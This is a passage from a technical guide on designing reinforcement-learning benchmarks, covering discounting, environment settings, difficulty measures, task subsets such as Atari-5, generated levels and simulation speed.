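The mismatch between discounted training and undiscounted scoring matters more as the horizon grows. Suppose one policy earns 1 point after 10 steps and another earns 3 points after 200 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, their discounted returns are 0.90 and 0.40, so training favours the first policy even though the second scores three times as high on the benchmark.

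A discount factor γ makes an agent look ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for 0.99 and 10,000 for 0.9999, so no single value is best for a suite that mixes short and long tasks. For Agent57, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained 32 policies on each game, with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999. A controller learned which policies earned the highest undiscounted return and used those more often.

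Skiing is the standard example of a late reward in Atari. The player steers downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the finishing time, but the game applies these penalties only at the finish. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) calculates that the discount factor should be at least about 1 − 1/500, or 0.998, because a near-optimal run takes about 500 decisions. With the common value of 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its size.

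A low discount factor also encourages the agent to ski slowly, because a later finish shrinks the discounted penalty. A slow run can take 4,500 decisions, which makes an even higher discount factor necessary. With a discount factor of about 0.9998, the researchers' modified DQN scored −3,697, against −4,203 for Agent57 and −4,337 for the reference human. It used less than 0.1% of Agent57's computation, but the researchers do not consider the comparison fair because they had tuned its settings for Skiing. Ordinary DQN with otherwise identical settings scored −29,751, so the high discount factor was not enough by itself.

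Accounts of Skiing's reward differ. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* describes a small time penalty at every step, while Aitchison et al. and Puigdomènech Badia et al. say the whole score arrives at the end. A designer can avoid this confusion by publishing the reward function as code along with a recorded episode.

Penalties can also teach an agent to do nothing. Toromanoff and colleagues note that random play in Tennis and Pitfall loses far more points than it wins, so agents learn to avoid playing. In Tennis they never serve, which gives them a score of zero. The reference human scores −8.3, so these agents count as better than human on the normalised scale.

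### Settings that change the task without changing the game

Two laboratories can train agents on the same Atari game but give them different tasks. Castro tested four software settings with DQN, using five seeds per game, and found that each could have a large effect on DQN's results.

Frame skip, which repeats each action for four frames (originally five), shortens the horizon. A half-hour game takes 108,000 decisions with a frame skip of 1 and 27,000 with a frame skip of 4. A manoeuvre that lasts 80 frames needs 80 correct choices in a row with a frame skip of 1 but only 20 with a frame skip of 4, so random exploration is far more likely to find it. However, a high frame skip makes control less precise.

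Frame stacking gives the agent the last few images together. Because frame skip and frame stacking had such large effects, Castro recommends treating Atari as a partially observable problem, in which the agent has to infer part of the state from what it has seen.

The action set can contain all 18 joystick and button combinations or only those with distinct effects in a given game, of which Phoenix has 8. The ALE uses the smaller set by default. Toromanoff and colleagues, following Machado and colleagues, prefer all 18 because the smaller set gives the agent knowledge specific to each game. They also found that the smaller set for some games had changed between versions of the standard Atari library, which had made a Breakout result hard to reproduce.

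Ending the training episode at each lost life teaches the agent that losing a life is bad, which may not be clear from the score. Of four popular libraries, StableBaselines3 and CleanRL do this by default, while Gymnasium and Dopamine do not. StableBaselines3 and CleanRL also press the fire button automatically at the start of games that require it, so an agent playing Breakout doesn't have to learn to launch the ball.

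Toromanoff and colleagues measured the combined effect of several settings by retraining Rainbow with sticky actions, the full action set and no life-loss signal. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%, its median score fell from the published 4.20% to 2.61%. This drop of 1.6 percentage points is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under identical conditions. They used their own implementation and only one seed for most games, so some of the drop may have other causes. Even so, an unreported setting could easily account for a claimed improvement.

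A new benchmark should therefore fix these settings in the environment itself, under a version number, and not leave them to each user's library.

### Estimating difficulty before training

Researchers have tried to calculate how hard a task is without training an agent on it. Laidlaw and colleagues base their measure, the effective horizon, on a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). To choose its first action, GORP tries every sequence of the next *k* actions. It runs each sequence *m* times, acting at random afterwards until the episode ends, and averages the returns. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average, then repeats the process for each later action.

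With *A* actions and a horizon of *H*, this takes H² × A^k × m steps, which can also be written as:

steps = H² × A^E, where E = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest value of *E* that gives GORP a 50% chance of finding the optimal policy. In the 20-step corridor, a random continuation after a correct first choice succeeds with probability 1/2^19, so *m* has to be around 2^19 and the effective horizon is about 20. With partial credit, a few random continuations are enough to show which choice is better, so the effective horizon is small however long the corridor is.

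To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state of 155 deterministic environments from Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid, with horizons of 10 to 200 steps. They then trained PPO and DQN on each one for 5 million steps. PPO found the optimal policy in 95. In 80 of those, an agent could play optimally by always choosing the action with the best average return when followed by random play. The same was true of only 24 of the 60 where PPO failed.

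Among the solved environments, the number of training steps predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation with the actual number of 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.24 and 0.15 for a worst-case formula based on the full horizon. The effective horizon predicted each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results did. It also predicted with 86% accuracy whether an algorithm would solve a task. Always guessing "solved" would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN, so the gain for DQN is modest.

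The effective horizon is better at ranking tasks than at setting a training budget. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives an upper limit of about 184 million training steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The effective horizon was also weaker at predicting the effect of changing the reward. Across 77 versions of MiniGrid tasks with added intermediate rewards, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure reached 0.70 for DQN.

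Calculating the effective horizon usually requires a complete list of states, which is impossible to compile for a full-length Atari game. GORP doesn't need that list. On deterministic versions of seven full-length games, it beat both PPO and DQN in two and one of them in three more. It is therefore a useful baseline for any environment that can run without randomness.

Other measures come from the theory of tabular reinforcement learning, which deals with environments small enough to list every state. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) separates the difficulty of reaching all the states from the difficulty of working out the best policy once the agent has the data. The diameter, which measures the difficulty of reaching states, is the expected number of steps between the two states farthest apart, for an agent that takes the best route. It ignores rewards,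 so it is the same for the corridor with and without partial credit.

Suboptimality gaps measure how much return an agent loses by choosing a given action instead of the best one. Small gaps make the best action hard to identify, so theorists measure difficulty by summing 1/gap over all the inferior actions. Conserva and Rauber object that when all the gaps are tiny, this sum is huge even though almost any policy is nearly optimal. A third measure, the environmental value norm, captures how unpredictable the value of the next state is, so it is zero in any environment without randomness.

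Using the diameter and the value norm to choose 20 varied environments for each of four types of problem gave a wide spread of difficulty, even among environments with similar rules. UCRL2, the algorithm that performed most consistently on continuing tasks, did worse in environments with a larger diameter and value norm.

These measures transfer poorly to agents that use neural networks. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, built Pharos, a library of adjustable versions of a grid world, a frozen lake with holes, Freeway and Breakout. They trained DQN on each version twice, once with images and once with a list of numbers describing the same state. They then tried to predict DQN's regret (the total reward it lost during training compared with the best policy) from the effective horizon, the suboptimality gaps and the diameter.

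The combined model explained only 9% of the variation in regret, while separate models explained about 60% for the number lists and 30% for the images. Changing the observation format alone could make the same task easier or harder. DQN did better with number lists in the grid world and with images in Freeway and Breakout. In Freeway, the format was the only significant predictor.

Models fitted to a single type of environment did better, explaining up to 96% of the variation for the frozen lake. That figure is uncertain, because the model has five coefficients and the paper lists only 12 DQN results for the frozen lake. The low overall figure does not directly contradict Laidlaw and colleagues, who ranked only the tasks that an algorithm had solved and did not vary the observation format. A measure calculated from states and rewards cannot capture how hard it is for a network to interpret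 the screen.

A method that needs less computation is to run thousands of random, untrained networks and see how their scores vary. If some score much higher than others, the task should be easy to learn. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tests two formulas based on this idea, policy information capacity and policy-optimal information capacity. The tests used simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, with 10,000 random networks per task.

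A two-joint arm is harder to control than a one-joint arm, and training a standard algorithm confirmed this. But policy information capacity ranked the two-joint arm as the easiest when rewards were frequent. Policy-optimal information capacity ranked the two-joint task as easier with sparse rewards than with frequent ones, although the standard algorithm could not solve the sparse version without extra help. Plots of the random networks' scores were more informative than either formula because they correctly showed that the two-joint arm and the sparse reward were harder, but they could not distinguish a short one-joint arm from a long one.

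### Calibrating between floor and ceiling

No formula reliably predicts difficulty, so the designer has to run pilot experiments. The aim is a task easy enough that some algorithms beat random play (the floor) and hard enough that some fall short of the top score (the ceiling). Pong and Tennis are close to the ceiling for most algorithms, and the hard-exploration games are close to the floor for many, so scores on these games are a poor guide to an algorithm's median score.

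The designer should first make sure that the task has a solution, by writing a program that solves it or by having people play it, and record the best return. Random play comes next, for perhaps 10,000 episodes, and it costs very little because no network has to learn. If none of those episodes earns a reward, the true success rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. The designer can then estimate how many rewards a randomly exploring agent will find within the training budget. For the corridor with a budget of 1 million steps, the figures are:

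| Horizon | Expected successes in 1 million random steps | Runs that find no reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 488 | almost none |
| 12 | 20 | almost none |
| 16 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 95% |

The 16-step corridor is the worst choice for comparing algorithms that explore at random. If runs that find the reward score 100 and the others score 0, the standard deviation between seeds is about 49 points. By the formula for the number of seeds, detecting a 20-point difference would take more than 90 seeds per algorithm. The 12-step corridor needs far fewer, because nearly every run finds the reward and the scores reflect how well the algorithm learns from it.

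After testing random play, the designer should train a simple baseline, such as PPO with its default settings, and a strong one, the best available algorithm with proper tuning. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends tasks that are solvable and distinguish agents of different ability, and warns against making tasks harder merely by making them longer. Language-model agents need a different approach, based on target pass rates.

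The task is useful if the simple baseline clearly beats random play and the strong baseline clearly beats the simple one but falls short of the best known return. The noisier the results, the larger these gaps must be. With a standard deviation of 15 between seeds, four seeds per algorithm are enough to detect the difference between baselines that score 30 and 60, but scores of 55 and 60 require about 140 seeds per algorithm.

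A pilot that trains both baselines on 20 candidate tasks with three seeds each, at four GPU-hours per run, takes 480 GPU-hours, or only 9% of the example budget. Three seeds are too few to rank algorithms but enough to find tasks where neither baseline learns or both succeed.

When a task is too hard, the designer can shorten the horizon, add partial credit, start some episodes nearer the goal or increase the frame skip. It is best to change one thing at a time and keep each version, because this produces a series of tasks whose order of difficulty is known in advance. Nkhumise and colleagues recommend using such a series to test measures of difficulty, and it is just as useful for checking a benchmark. If the strong baseline learns a supposedly harder version faster, something is wrong with the task or its reward.

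When a task is too easy, the designer should first double the time limit and score the same trained agents again to check whether they were running out of time. If their scores double and their ranking stays the same, they had already mastered the task, and a longer episode will not make it harder.

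## Choosing which tasks to include and how many

Pilot runs often leave a designer with more usable tasks than researchers can realistically run. The designer therefore needs to know what extra tasks add and whether a few tasks can represent the rest.

### More tasks or more seeds

A researcher with a fixed number of training runs can spread them over many tasks or repeat them on a few. Suppose the true difference between two algorithms varies from task to task with a standard deviation of σ_t, and the measured difference on any one task varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ_s. With *n* tasks and *k* seeds per task, the average difference has a variance of:

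variance = σ_t² / n + σ_s² / (n × k)

If both standard deviations are 30 points and the researcher can run each algorithm 20 times, four tasks with five seeds each give a standard error of about 16 points, while 20 tasks with one seed each give about 9.5.

Using more tasks has no advantage if the researcher only wants to know which algorithm is better on the tasks in the suite, because the first term drops out and both designs are equally precise. Agarwal and colleagues' bootstrap interval applies only to this narrower question. It keeps the set of tasks fixed, so it can't show whether a different set would have produced a different winner.

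*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* tests whether using fewer datasets changes which algorithm ranks first, among algorithms that learn from recorded data. The study tuned and ranked ten such algorithms on 57 continuous-control datasets, then drew 2,000 random subsets of those datasets at each of four sizes and ranked the algorithms again on each subset.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
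|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

These rates count only subsets in which another algorithm led on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. They would probably be lower if only two algorithms were compared, since several of the ten had close scores. But suites of 10 to 15 tasks are common. The paper that introduced the Decision Transformer, one of the ten algorithms, reported results on 12 continuous-control datasets.

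### How the choice of tasks decides the winner

The same effect occurs on Atari. Castro trained DQN and Rainbow with five seeds per game and compared their interquartile means over different subsets of games. Which algorithm ranked higher depended on the subset, even though Rainbow is an improved version of DQN.

A small suite can reverse the ranking of two algorithms. According to the tables in *Rainbow* (2017), which introduced the algorithm, DQN outscored Rainbow in Bowling, Robotank, Tennis and Venture, so a suite of those four games would rank DQN higher. A less contrived example is the set of seven games that researchers use to test exploration: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. On these, Rainbow's average normalised score is 28, while Distributional DQN, one of the algorithms that Rainbow combines, averages 42. On the full suite, Rainbow's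 median is 227 and Distributional DQN's is 147. Almost the whole reversal comes from one game, Venture, where Distributional DQN scored 1,107 points and Rainbow 5.5. Without Venture, Distributional DQN averages 34 and Rainbow 32.

Even two versions of the same task can give different results. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares the Hopper robot in two popular suites, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both versions use the same physics simulator and give the robot the same goal.

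In Gym, the robot receives a bonus for staying upright and another for speed, and the episode ends when it falls. In DeepMind Control, the robot has an extra joint, the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and the episode continues for 1,000 steps even if the robot falls at the start. A fallen robot gets no reward for the rest of the episode, so rewards are much sparser in practice.

Voelcker and colleagues ran three reward-based algorithms on the Gym and DeepMind Control versions of Hopper, with 30 seeds each. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm for continuous control. MBPO builds on SAC by training a second network to predict what the environment will do and learning partly from these predictions. ALM also learns a model of the environment. On Gym's version, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On DeepMind Control's version, SAC struggled but learned something, while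 MBPO and ALM earned no reward.

They also tested a version of Gym Hopper that did not end the episode after a fall. MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so ending episodes after a fall explains only part of the difference. A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, ignores the reward and tries to learn behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Its developers had shown it learning a variety of hops and other movements in Gym. In DeepMind Control, it learned to fall into different static poses, which are just as easy to tell apart.

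In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found the same pattern across more tasks than Hopper. With identical settings, MBPO matched or beat SAC on six Gym tasks but usually did worse on 15 DeepMind Control tasks. On six of those 15, it never improved on a random policy. ALM also failed on those six tasks but learned well once the researchers removed its model-generated data.

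About 1,000 papers had cited MBPO by late 2024, yet Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two that reported running it on DeepMind Control. They attribute this partly to the compute required. One of their plots, covering six tasks, would have taken more than 100 GPU-days with the original code, or 45% of the example budget. Their faster version took about four GPU-days. A slow algorithm can therefore keep a good reputation because few researchers have the compute to test it on a second suite.

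Barkley and Fridovich-Keil were too pessimistic when they concluded that the failure was fundamental, a conclusion they drew because none of the remedies they tried worked consistently. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) traced the failure to specific causes and describes a modified MBPO that beats SAC on every DeepMind Control task tested except two hopper tasks. Testing on the second suite had exposed weaknesses that researchers could repair.

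To decide which versions of a task to include, a designer can change one feature at a time, such as the ending rule or the scale of the reward, and run two or three unrelated algorithms on each version. If the algorithms' ranking changes, the suite should include both versions. Otherwise, the second version adds computation but little information.

### Atari-5

If many tasks rank algorithms in the same way, a few of them should be enough. Aitchison and colleagues tested this idea on the ALE by looking for the five games whose scores best predict an algorithm's median score over all 57.

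They began with published scores for 116 algorithms and kept the 62 that had results for at least 40 games. They also dropped one game, Surround, because too few of these algorithms had played it. After normalising each score, they took its logarithm:

log score = log₁₀(1 + s)

Here *s* is the normalised score, with negative values set to 0. The logarithm stops games with very high scores from dominating, and adding 1 gives random play a value of 0.

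They then fitted a linear regression to every possible set of five games, about 3.8 million sets. Each regression predicts the log of the median as a weighted sum of the five log scores. The regressions have no constant term, so an algorithm that scores 0 on all five games gets a predicted median of 0.

They compared the sets using ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the algorithms into ten groups and predicting each group's medians with weights fitted on the other nine. The set with the smallest average squared error became Atari-5. The search took about an hour on a 12-core computer because it used only published scores.

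Atari-3 is the best three games from Atari-5, and Atari-1 is the best single game from Atari-3, so a researcher can start with one game and add others later without wasting any runs.

| Subset | Games | R² | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-1 | Name This Game | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Atari-3 | Battle Zone, Name This Game, Phoenix | 0.976 | 13.7% |
| Atari-5 | Atari-3 plus Double Dunk and Q\*bert | 0.984 | 10.4% |
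| Atari-10 | Atari-5 plus Amidar, Bowling, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master and River Raid | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| DQN's original games | Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Space Invaders | 0.756 | 38.9% |

R² is the share of the variation in log medians that the prediction explains. Name This Game alone predicts the median better than the seven games DQN's developers used in 2013. Scores on some of those seven, such as Pong, are too close to the maximum to be very informative.

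Rainbow's published scores show how the calculation works:

| Game | Raw score | Normalised score | Log score | Weight | Log score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 62,010 | 171.3 | 2.236 | 0.3820 | 0.8542 |
| Double Dunk | −0.3 | 848.8 | 2.929 | 0.0679 | 0.1989 |
| Name This Game | 13,136 | 188.4 | 2.277 | 0.3108 | 0.7078 |
| Phoenix | 108,528.6 | 1,662.8 | 3.221 | 0.1241 | 0.3997 |
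| Q\*bert | 33,817.5 | 253.2 | 2.405 | 0.0805 | 0.1936 |

The last column adds up to 2.354, and 10^2.354 − 1 is about 225. Rainbow's true median is 227, so the error is under 1%.

The games in Atari-5 have very different weights. Doubling a high score in Battle Zone raises the Atari-5 score by about 30%, while doubling one in Double Dunk raises it by about 5%. The low weight on Double Dunk is fortunate, because its normalised scores are very sensitive. The reference human scores only 2.15 points more than random play, so a single point changes the normalised score by 47.

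### What a subset cannot preserve

No subset of the games can rank every pair of algorithms correctly. Aitchison and colleagues prove this by imagining two algorithms with equal scores in every game except one outside the subset. The algorithm that does better in that game is better overall, but the two have equal scores on the subset.

A subset can still satisfy a weaker condition. If algorithm A scores at least as high as algorithm B in every game, A's subset score should never be lower than B's. Any weighted sum with no negative weights meets this condition, whether it uses raw scores or their logarithms, because the logarithm preserves order. This guarantee has limited use because one algorithm rarely does at least as well as another in every game, and even DQN beats Rainbow in a few.

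In a more practical test, Aitchison and colleagues asked whether Atari-5 would have changed the conclusions of a published paper that was not in their data. The paper compared a new algorithm, C2D, with three existing ones.

| Algorithm | True median | Atari-5 score |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | 109 | 96 |
| IQN | 129 | 95 |
| C2D | 133 | 111 |
| Rainbow | 147 | 118 |

C2D still ranks below Rainbow and above the other two, so the paper's main conclusion holds. But Atari-5 ranks C51 above IQN, although IQN's true median is 18% higher. The Atari-5 scores are also 18.9% too low on average, almost twice the error in the original data. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that different environment settings caused this. When they divided all the scores by Rainbow's, the average error fell to 6.7%. They therefore advise researchers to compare Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores.

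The search may also have made the 10.4% error look too good. It compared 3.8 million sets on the same 62 algorithms, so the best set's low error is probably partly due to chance. The cross-validation is also less strict than it appears, because the data include several versions of some algorithms, such as three of LASER and two of MuZero. A held-out algorithm therefore often has a near-copy among those used to fit the weights.

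Atari-5 predicts scores least accurately for the hard-exploration games. Its five games predict the scores in 17 other games well, with an R² above 0.8, but are poor predictors for Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. The formula that Aitchison and colleagues fitted for Montezuma's Revenge has a weight of −1.161 on Name This Game, so a better score in Name This Game lowers the prediction. The poor predictions are partly due to choosing the subset to predict the median score. An algorithm with a median of 200 could go from 0 to 100 in all seven hard-exploration games without changing its median, so a subset chosen to predict the median doesn't need to include them. Aitchison and colleagues recommend running these games separately when exploration matters.

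### What five games cost

At 240 GPU-hours per game, one seed of Rainbow on Atari-5 takes 1,200 GPU-hours. The example budget of 5,376 GPU-hours covers four such runs, enough for two seeds each of two algorithms. That leaves 576 GPU-hours for tuning. Adding the seven hard-exploration games would raise the cost to 2,880 GPU-hours per seed, so the budget would cover only one run.

Atari-5 makes a full-length evaluation possible for a small laboratory, but not a statistically sound one. Training for fewer frames helps more. At 40 million frames, or about 36 hours per game, one seed on Atari-5 takes 180 GPU-hours, and two algorithms with ten seeds each take 3,600. Aitchison and colleagues consider their weights robust to the length of training, because the data include algorithms trained for from 50 million frames to Agent57's 90 billion. The weights are less trustworthy for very short runs such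 as Atari 100k, because the weakest algorithms in the data have median scores of about 56 and the regression was not fitted to scores far below that.

### Subset selection since Atari-5

Atari-5 relied on published scores from dozens of algorithms, which a new benchmark doesn't have. A pilot with two baselines on 20 tasks gives far too little data to fit weights. The designer of a new suite should therefore release all the tasks, collect results, and publish an official subset later. Until then, a few randomly chosen tasks from each category make a reasonable small version.

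*ARLBench* (2024) adapts the method to benchmark automatic hyperparameter tuning. Its subsets therefore have to predict how hyperparameter settings rank, whereas Atari-5 predicts how well algorithms score. The best subset depended on the algorithm, so *ARLBench* uses five of 21 environments for PPO, five of 13 for DQN and four of eight for SAC. Training once on all three subsets takes 2.93 GPU-hours, compared with 7.12 for the full sets.

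Most of the work from 2026 concerns language-model agents, for which each attempt costs money. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied eight benchmarks and, unlike Aitchison and colleagues, chose each subset of tasks without using the scores of the agents it would be tested on. The best selection method in each test preserved the agents' rankings well, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. Predictions of their scores were much less reliable, with R² falling from 0.90 to 0.54 when the test agents were a random fifth of the total. A subset may therefore be good enough to rank agents but still give misleading scores.

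Ndzomga's selection rule keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. If a share *p* of agents passes a task, the information it gives about their ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when half of them pass, 0.21 at the edges of the band and only 0.05 when 95% pass. The rule removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, and those that remained ranked agents more reliably than random subsets did. It doesn't work for every benchmark. SciCode, for example, had only four tasks in the band.

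Other results suggest that careful task selection does little to improve a ranking. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a 40-task subset that needs 17% of the runs of the full benchmark. The two rankings of 25 entries had a Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of 0.94, which means that about 97% of pairs kept their order. But almost any subset of that size with an equal number of tasks per category did nearly as well, and careful selection mainly made the scores more accurate.

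*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) analyses farthest-first selection, which chooses varied tasks by repeatedly adding the one least similar to those already chosen. It derives upper bounds on the ranking error that shrink as the subset covers more of the full set. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, looks for the smallest subset that consistently preserves the agents' ranking, and tests each agent on a subset chosen using the other agents' results.

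A subset also becomes less reliable once developers tune for it. The Atari-5 weights come from the scores of algorithms whose developers mostly did not know those five games would matter. If later developers tune for Battle Zone, which has the largest weight, their Atari-5 scores will rise faster than their median scores on the full suite. Occasional runs on the full suite would reveal this.

### Generated tasks

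Another way to increase coverage is to write a program that generates tasks, as Procgen does for its levels. XLand-MiniGrid generates small grid worlds with different rules and goals, and Kinetix generates two-dimensional physics puzzles. A single training run can cover thousands of generated levels. The designer can also hold back some levels for testing, to see whether the agent has learned a skill or memorised the training levels.

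But a thousand levels are not a thousand independent tasks. Suppose the difference between two algorithms varies across levels, and the differences on any two levels from the same generator have a correlation of ρ. The levels are then worth as much as a smaller number of unrelated tasks:

effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If scores on levels from the same generator have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, a thousand levels from one generator give about as much information as two independent tasks, and a million levels give almost no more. Four generators with 250 levels each give about as much as eight. Once a generator has produced enough levels to prevent memorisation, the designer gains more by writing a new generator than by producing more levels. The designer can roughly estimate ρ from pilot runs by recording the scores for each level separately.

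*CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) questions whether generated levels test generalisation at all. In Procgen's Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The layout, the floor texture and the position of the cheese change from level to level, but the rules do not. The paper argues that the hard part is therefore recognising the mouse, the cheese and the walls in the image, and that such benchmarks mostly test how well a network interprets pictures. It points out that Procgen's designers used the benchmark to show that one image-processing network was better than another.

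CARL takes familiar environments and varies physical properties such as gravity, friction or the length of a pole. The researcher chooses the values and can therefore test an agent on gravity slightly or far outside the range it trained on. Earlier studies had also varied the pole length in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, but their results were not comparable because each used its own range, so CARL fixes the ranges.

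An agent that handles every variation in CARL has learned to cope with changes in physics but has met few new goals, because 98% of CARL's 131 adjustable properties affect the environment's dynamics and only 5% affect the reward. Procgen's levels and CARL's settings therefore cover different things, and neither replaces a varied set of games.

A designer can get more variety by making it easy for researchers to write level generators. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MiniHack, a toolkit based on the dungeon game NetHack. Each generator is a short script that describes a type of level, such as a room crossed by two rivers of lava, water or ice, with two monsters in random places. The existing generators include navigation tasks, tasks that teach particular skills and tasks adapted from other benchmarks.

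Generators can also produce tasks with a known best score, which most hand-made tasks lack. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) start with a chosen policy and work backwards to construct a control problem for which that policy is optimal. They can then measure how far each algorithm falls short of the optimum. The method works only for a particular mathematical class of control problems, so it gains precision but limits task coverage.

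### Separate tasks for tuning and testing

If researchers choose hyperparameters on the same tasks they report results on, the results partly measure how well those settings suit those tasks. Bellemare and colleagues avoided this by tuning on separate games, but Castro observes that many researchers now tune and test on the same games. He recommends tuning on one set and testing on another, with no games in common.

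Aitchison and colleagues provide a tuning set, Atari-3-Val, made up of Assault, Ms. Pacman and Yar's Revenge. It shares no games with Atari-5 and predicts the median with an error of about 17%. At 40 million frames, one run on these three games takes 108 GPU-hours. If a laboratory sets aside 3,600 GPU-hours for the final comparison, it has enough left for 16 tuning runs, or eight settings for each of two algorithms with one seed per setting.

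Different games can still be too similar. Alien and Ms. Pacman are the most strongly correlated pair in the ALE, because both are maze games with nearly the same rules. If a suite put one in the tuning set and the other in the test set, the two sets would not be truly separate. Designers should therefore check the correlation between scores on tuning and test tasks, and put closely related tasks in the same set.

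Procedurally generated suites make it easy to train and test on different levels, but this protects only against agents memorising levels. Hyperparameters tuned on a generator's levels will still suit that generator. A stricter design is to tune on some generators and test on others.

### Researchers who write their own tasks

Benchmark designers often have an algorithm or theory they want to succeed, and they may unintentionally choose tasks that suit it. Castro calls this experimenter bias and considers it common in suites built specifically for reinforcement learning, so he favours the Atari games and suggests extending an existing benchmark before creating a new one.

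Using existing games doesn't remove the bias, because researchers still choose which ones to report. DQN's developers used seven Atari games in 2013, and A3C later appeared with results on five of them. The *JumpStart* researchers searched their 8,000 random subsets and found, for each of ACT, DT and BCQ, a suite of 10 to 12 datasets on which that algorithm came first by a clear margin. Someone promoting any of the three could therefore present a suite of normal size as evidence.

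Bias can also enter through the criteria for a good benchmark. Benjamins and colleagues compare CARL with 12 other benchmarks and conclude that it is the only one that is fully open source and gives fine-grained control over a diverse set of tasks. This may well be true, but they built CARL to provide control over task properties, which is one of the criteria.

A designer can reduce the problem by publishing the rule for choosing tasks before running any algorithm, and by listing every rejected task with the reason. Researchers with competing approaches can contribute some of the tasks. The designer should also report scores for each task to show which ones produce the advantage. If removing one or two tasks changes the winner, as removing Venture nearly does when Rainbow is compared with Distributional DQN, the designer should say so next to the overall score.

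## Making the environment run fast and what is lost by it

Speeding up the environment seems the most direct way to make a benchmark accessible, because it shortens every run on every task. How much it helps depends on the share of training time spent running the environment.

### Where the training time goes

During training, the computer's main processor (CPU) repeatedly simulates the next step of the game and copies the observation to the GPU. The GPU runs the neural network to choose an action and sends the action back to the CPU. It also periodically updates the network's weights. A faster simulator reduces only the time spent on simulation.

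If simulation takes a share *f* of the training time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole run speeds up by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If simulation takes half of the training time, a simulator ten times faster makes training 1.8 times faster, and an infinitely fast one only doubles the speed. If simulation takes 90% of the training time, the maximum speedup is a factor of ten.

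The emulator takes up little of Rainbow's training time. Weng, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *EnvPool*, ran Pong on a laptop in a single thread at 4,893 frames per second. At that speed, 200 million frames take about 11 hours, so a faster emulator could cut at most 5% from a ten-day training run. PPO uses the GPU much more efficiently because it collects data from many copies of the game at once and processes it in large batches, so the environment can easily become the slowest part.

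A designer can measure the share of training time spent in the environment before rewriting anything. They time a baseline's training, then time it again with the environment replaced by a dummy that immediately returns a stored observation. The difference is the most time that a faster simulator could save.

The three main ways to speed up an environment are shrinking the task, running many copies of it on the CPU, and rewriting it to run on the GPU alongside the network.

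### Shrinking the task

A smaller task reduces computation in the network as well as the simulator. *MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019) rebuilds Seaquest, Breakout, Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders on a 10 by 10 grid. An Atari screen has 100,800 colour values, whereas the agent in MinAtar's Breakout receives 400 numbers, in four grids that mark the positions of the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the ball's previous square. The previous square shows which way the ball is moving, so the agent doesn't need a stack of recent images.

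Young and Tian also simplified the games. They cut the 18 actions to six by removing diagonal moves and the option to fire while moving. Each game has a single life, and nearly every reward is 0 or 1. Their Space Invaders has no bunkers, which are hard to reproduce on such a small grid, and no mystery ship crossing the top of the screen.

MinAtar trained each agent for 5 million frames, a tenth of the 50 million decisions usual for Atari, and used a much smaller network than the original DQN's. On Seaquest, DQN took about 8 milliseconds per frame on a CPU, or 5 with a GPU, so a full run takes about 11 hours without a GPU. The game itself took only 0.03 of those 8 milliseconds. MinAtar therefore runs fast mainly because its network is small and its training is short, and a faster version of the games would save less than 0.4% of the time.

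The computational savings let Young and Tian run 30 seeds per game and search over learning rates, which few Atari studies have the compute to do. Unlike Atari, MinAtar doesn't test whether an agent can learn to interpret a screen. Young and Tian accept this because they see MinAtar as a place to check ideas, not as a challenge like Go or the original ALE. Gridworlds shrink the task even further, which let Reveron-Fonseca run his red ball study on a laptop.

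### Running many copies on the processor

When researchers need the original game, they can run many copies in parallel. Python programs usually do this by giving each copy its own process. Weng and colleagues wrote EnvPool in C++, a faster language, with a fixed pool of threads that take turns running the copies. They measured the following speeds on Pong, in frames per second:

| Method | Laptop, 12 cores | Workstation, 32 cores | Server, 256 cores |
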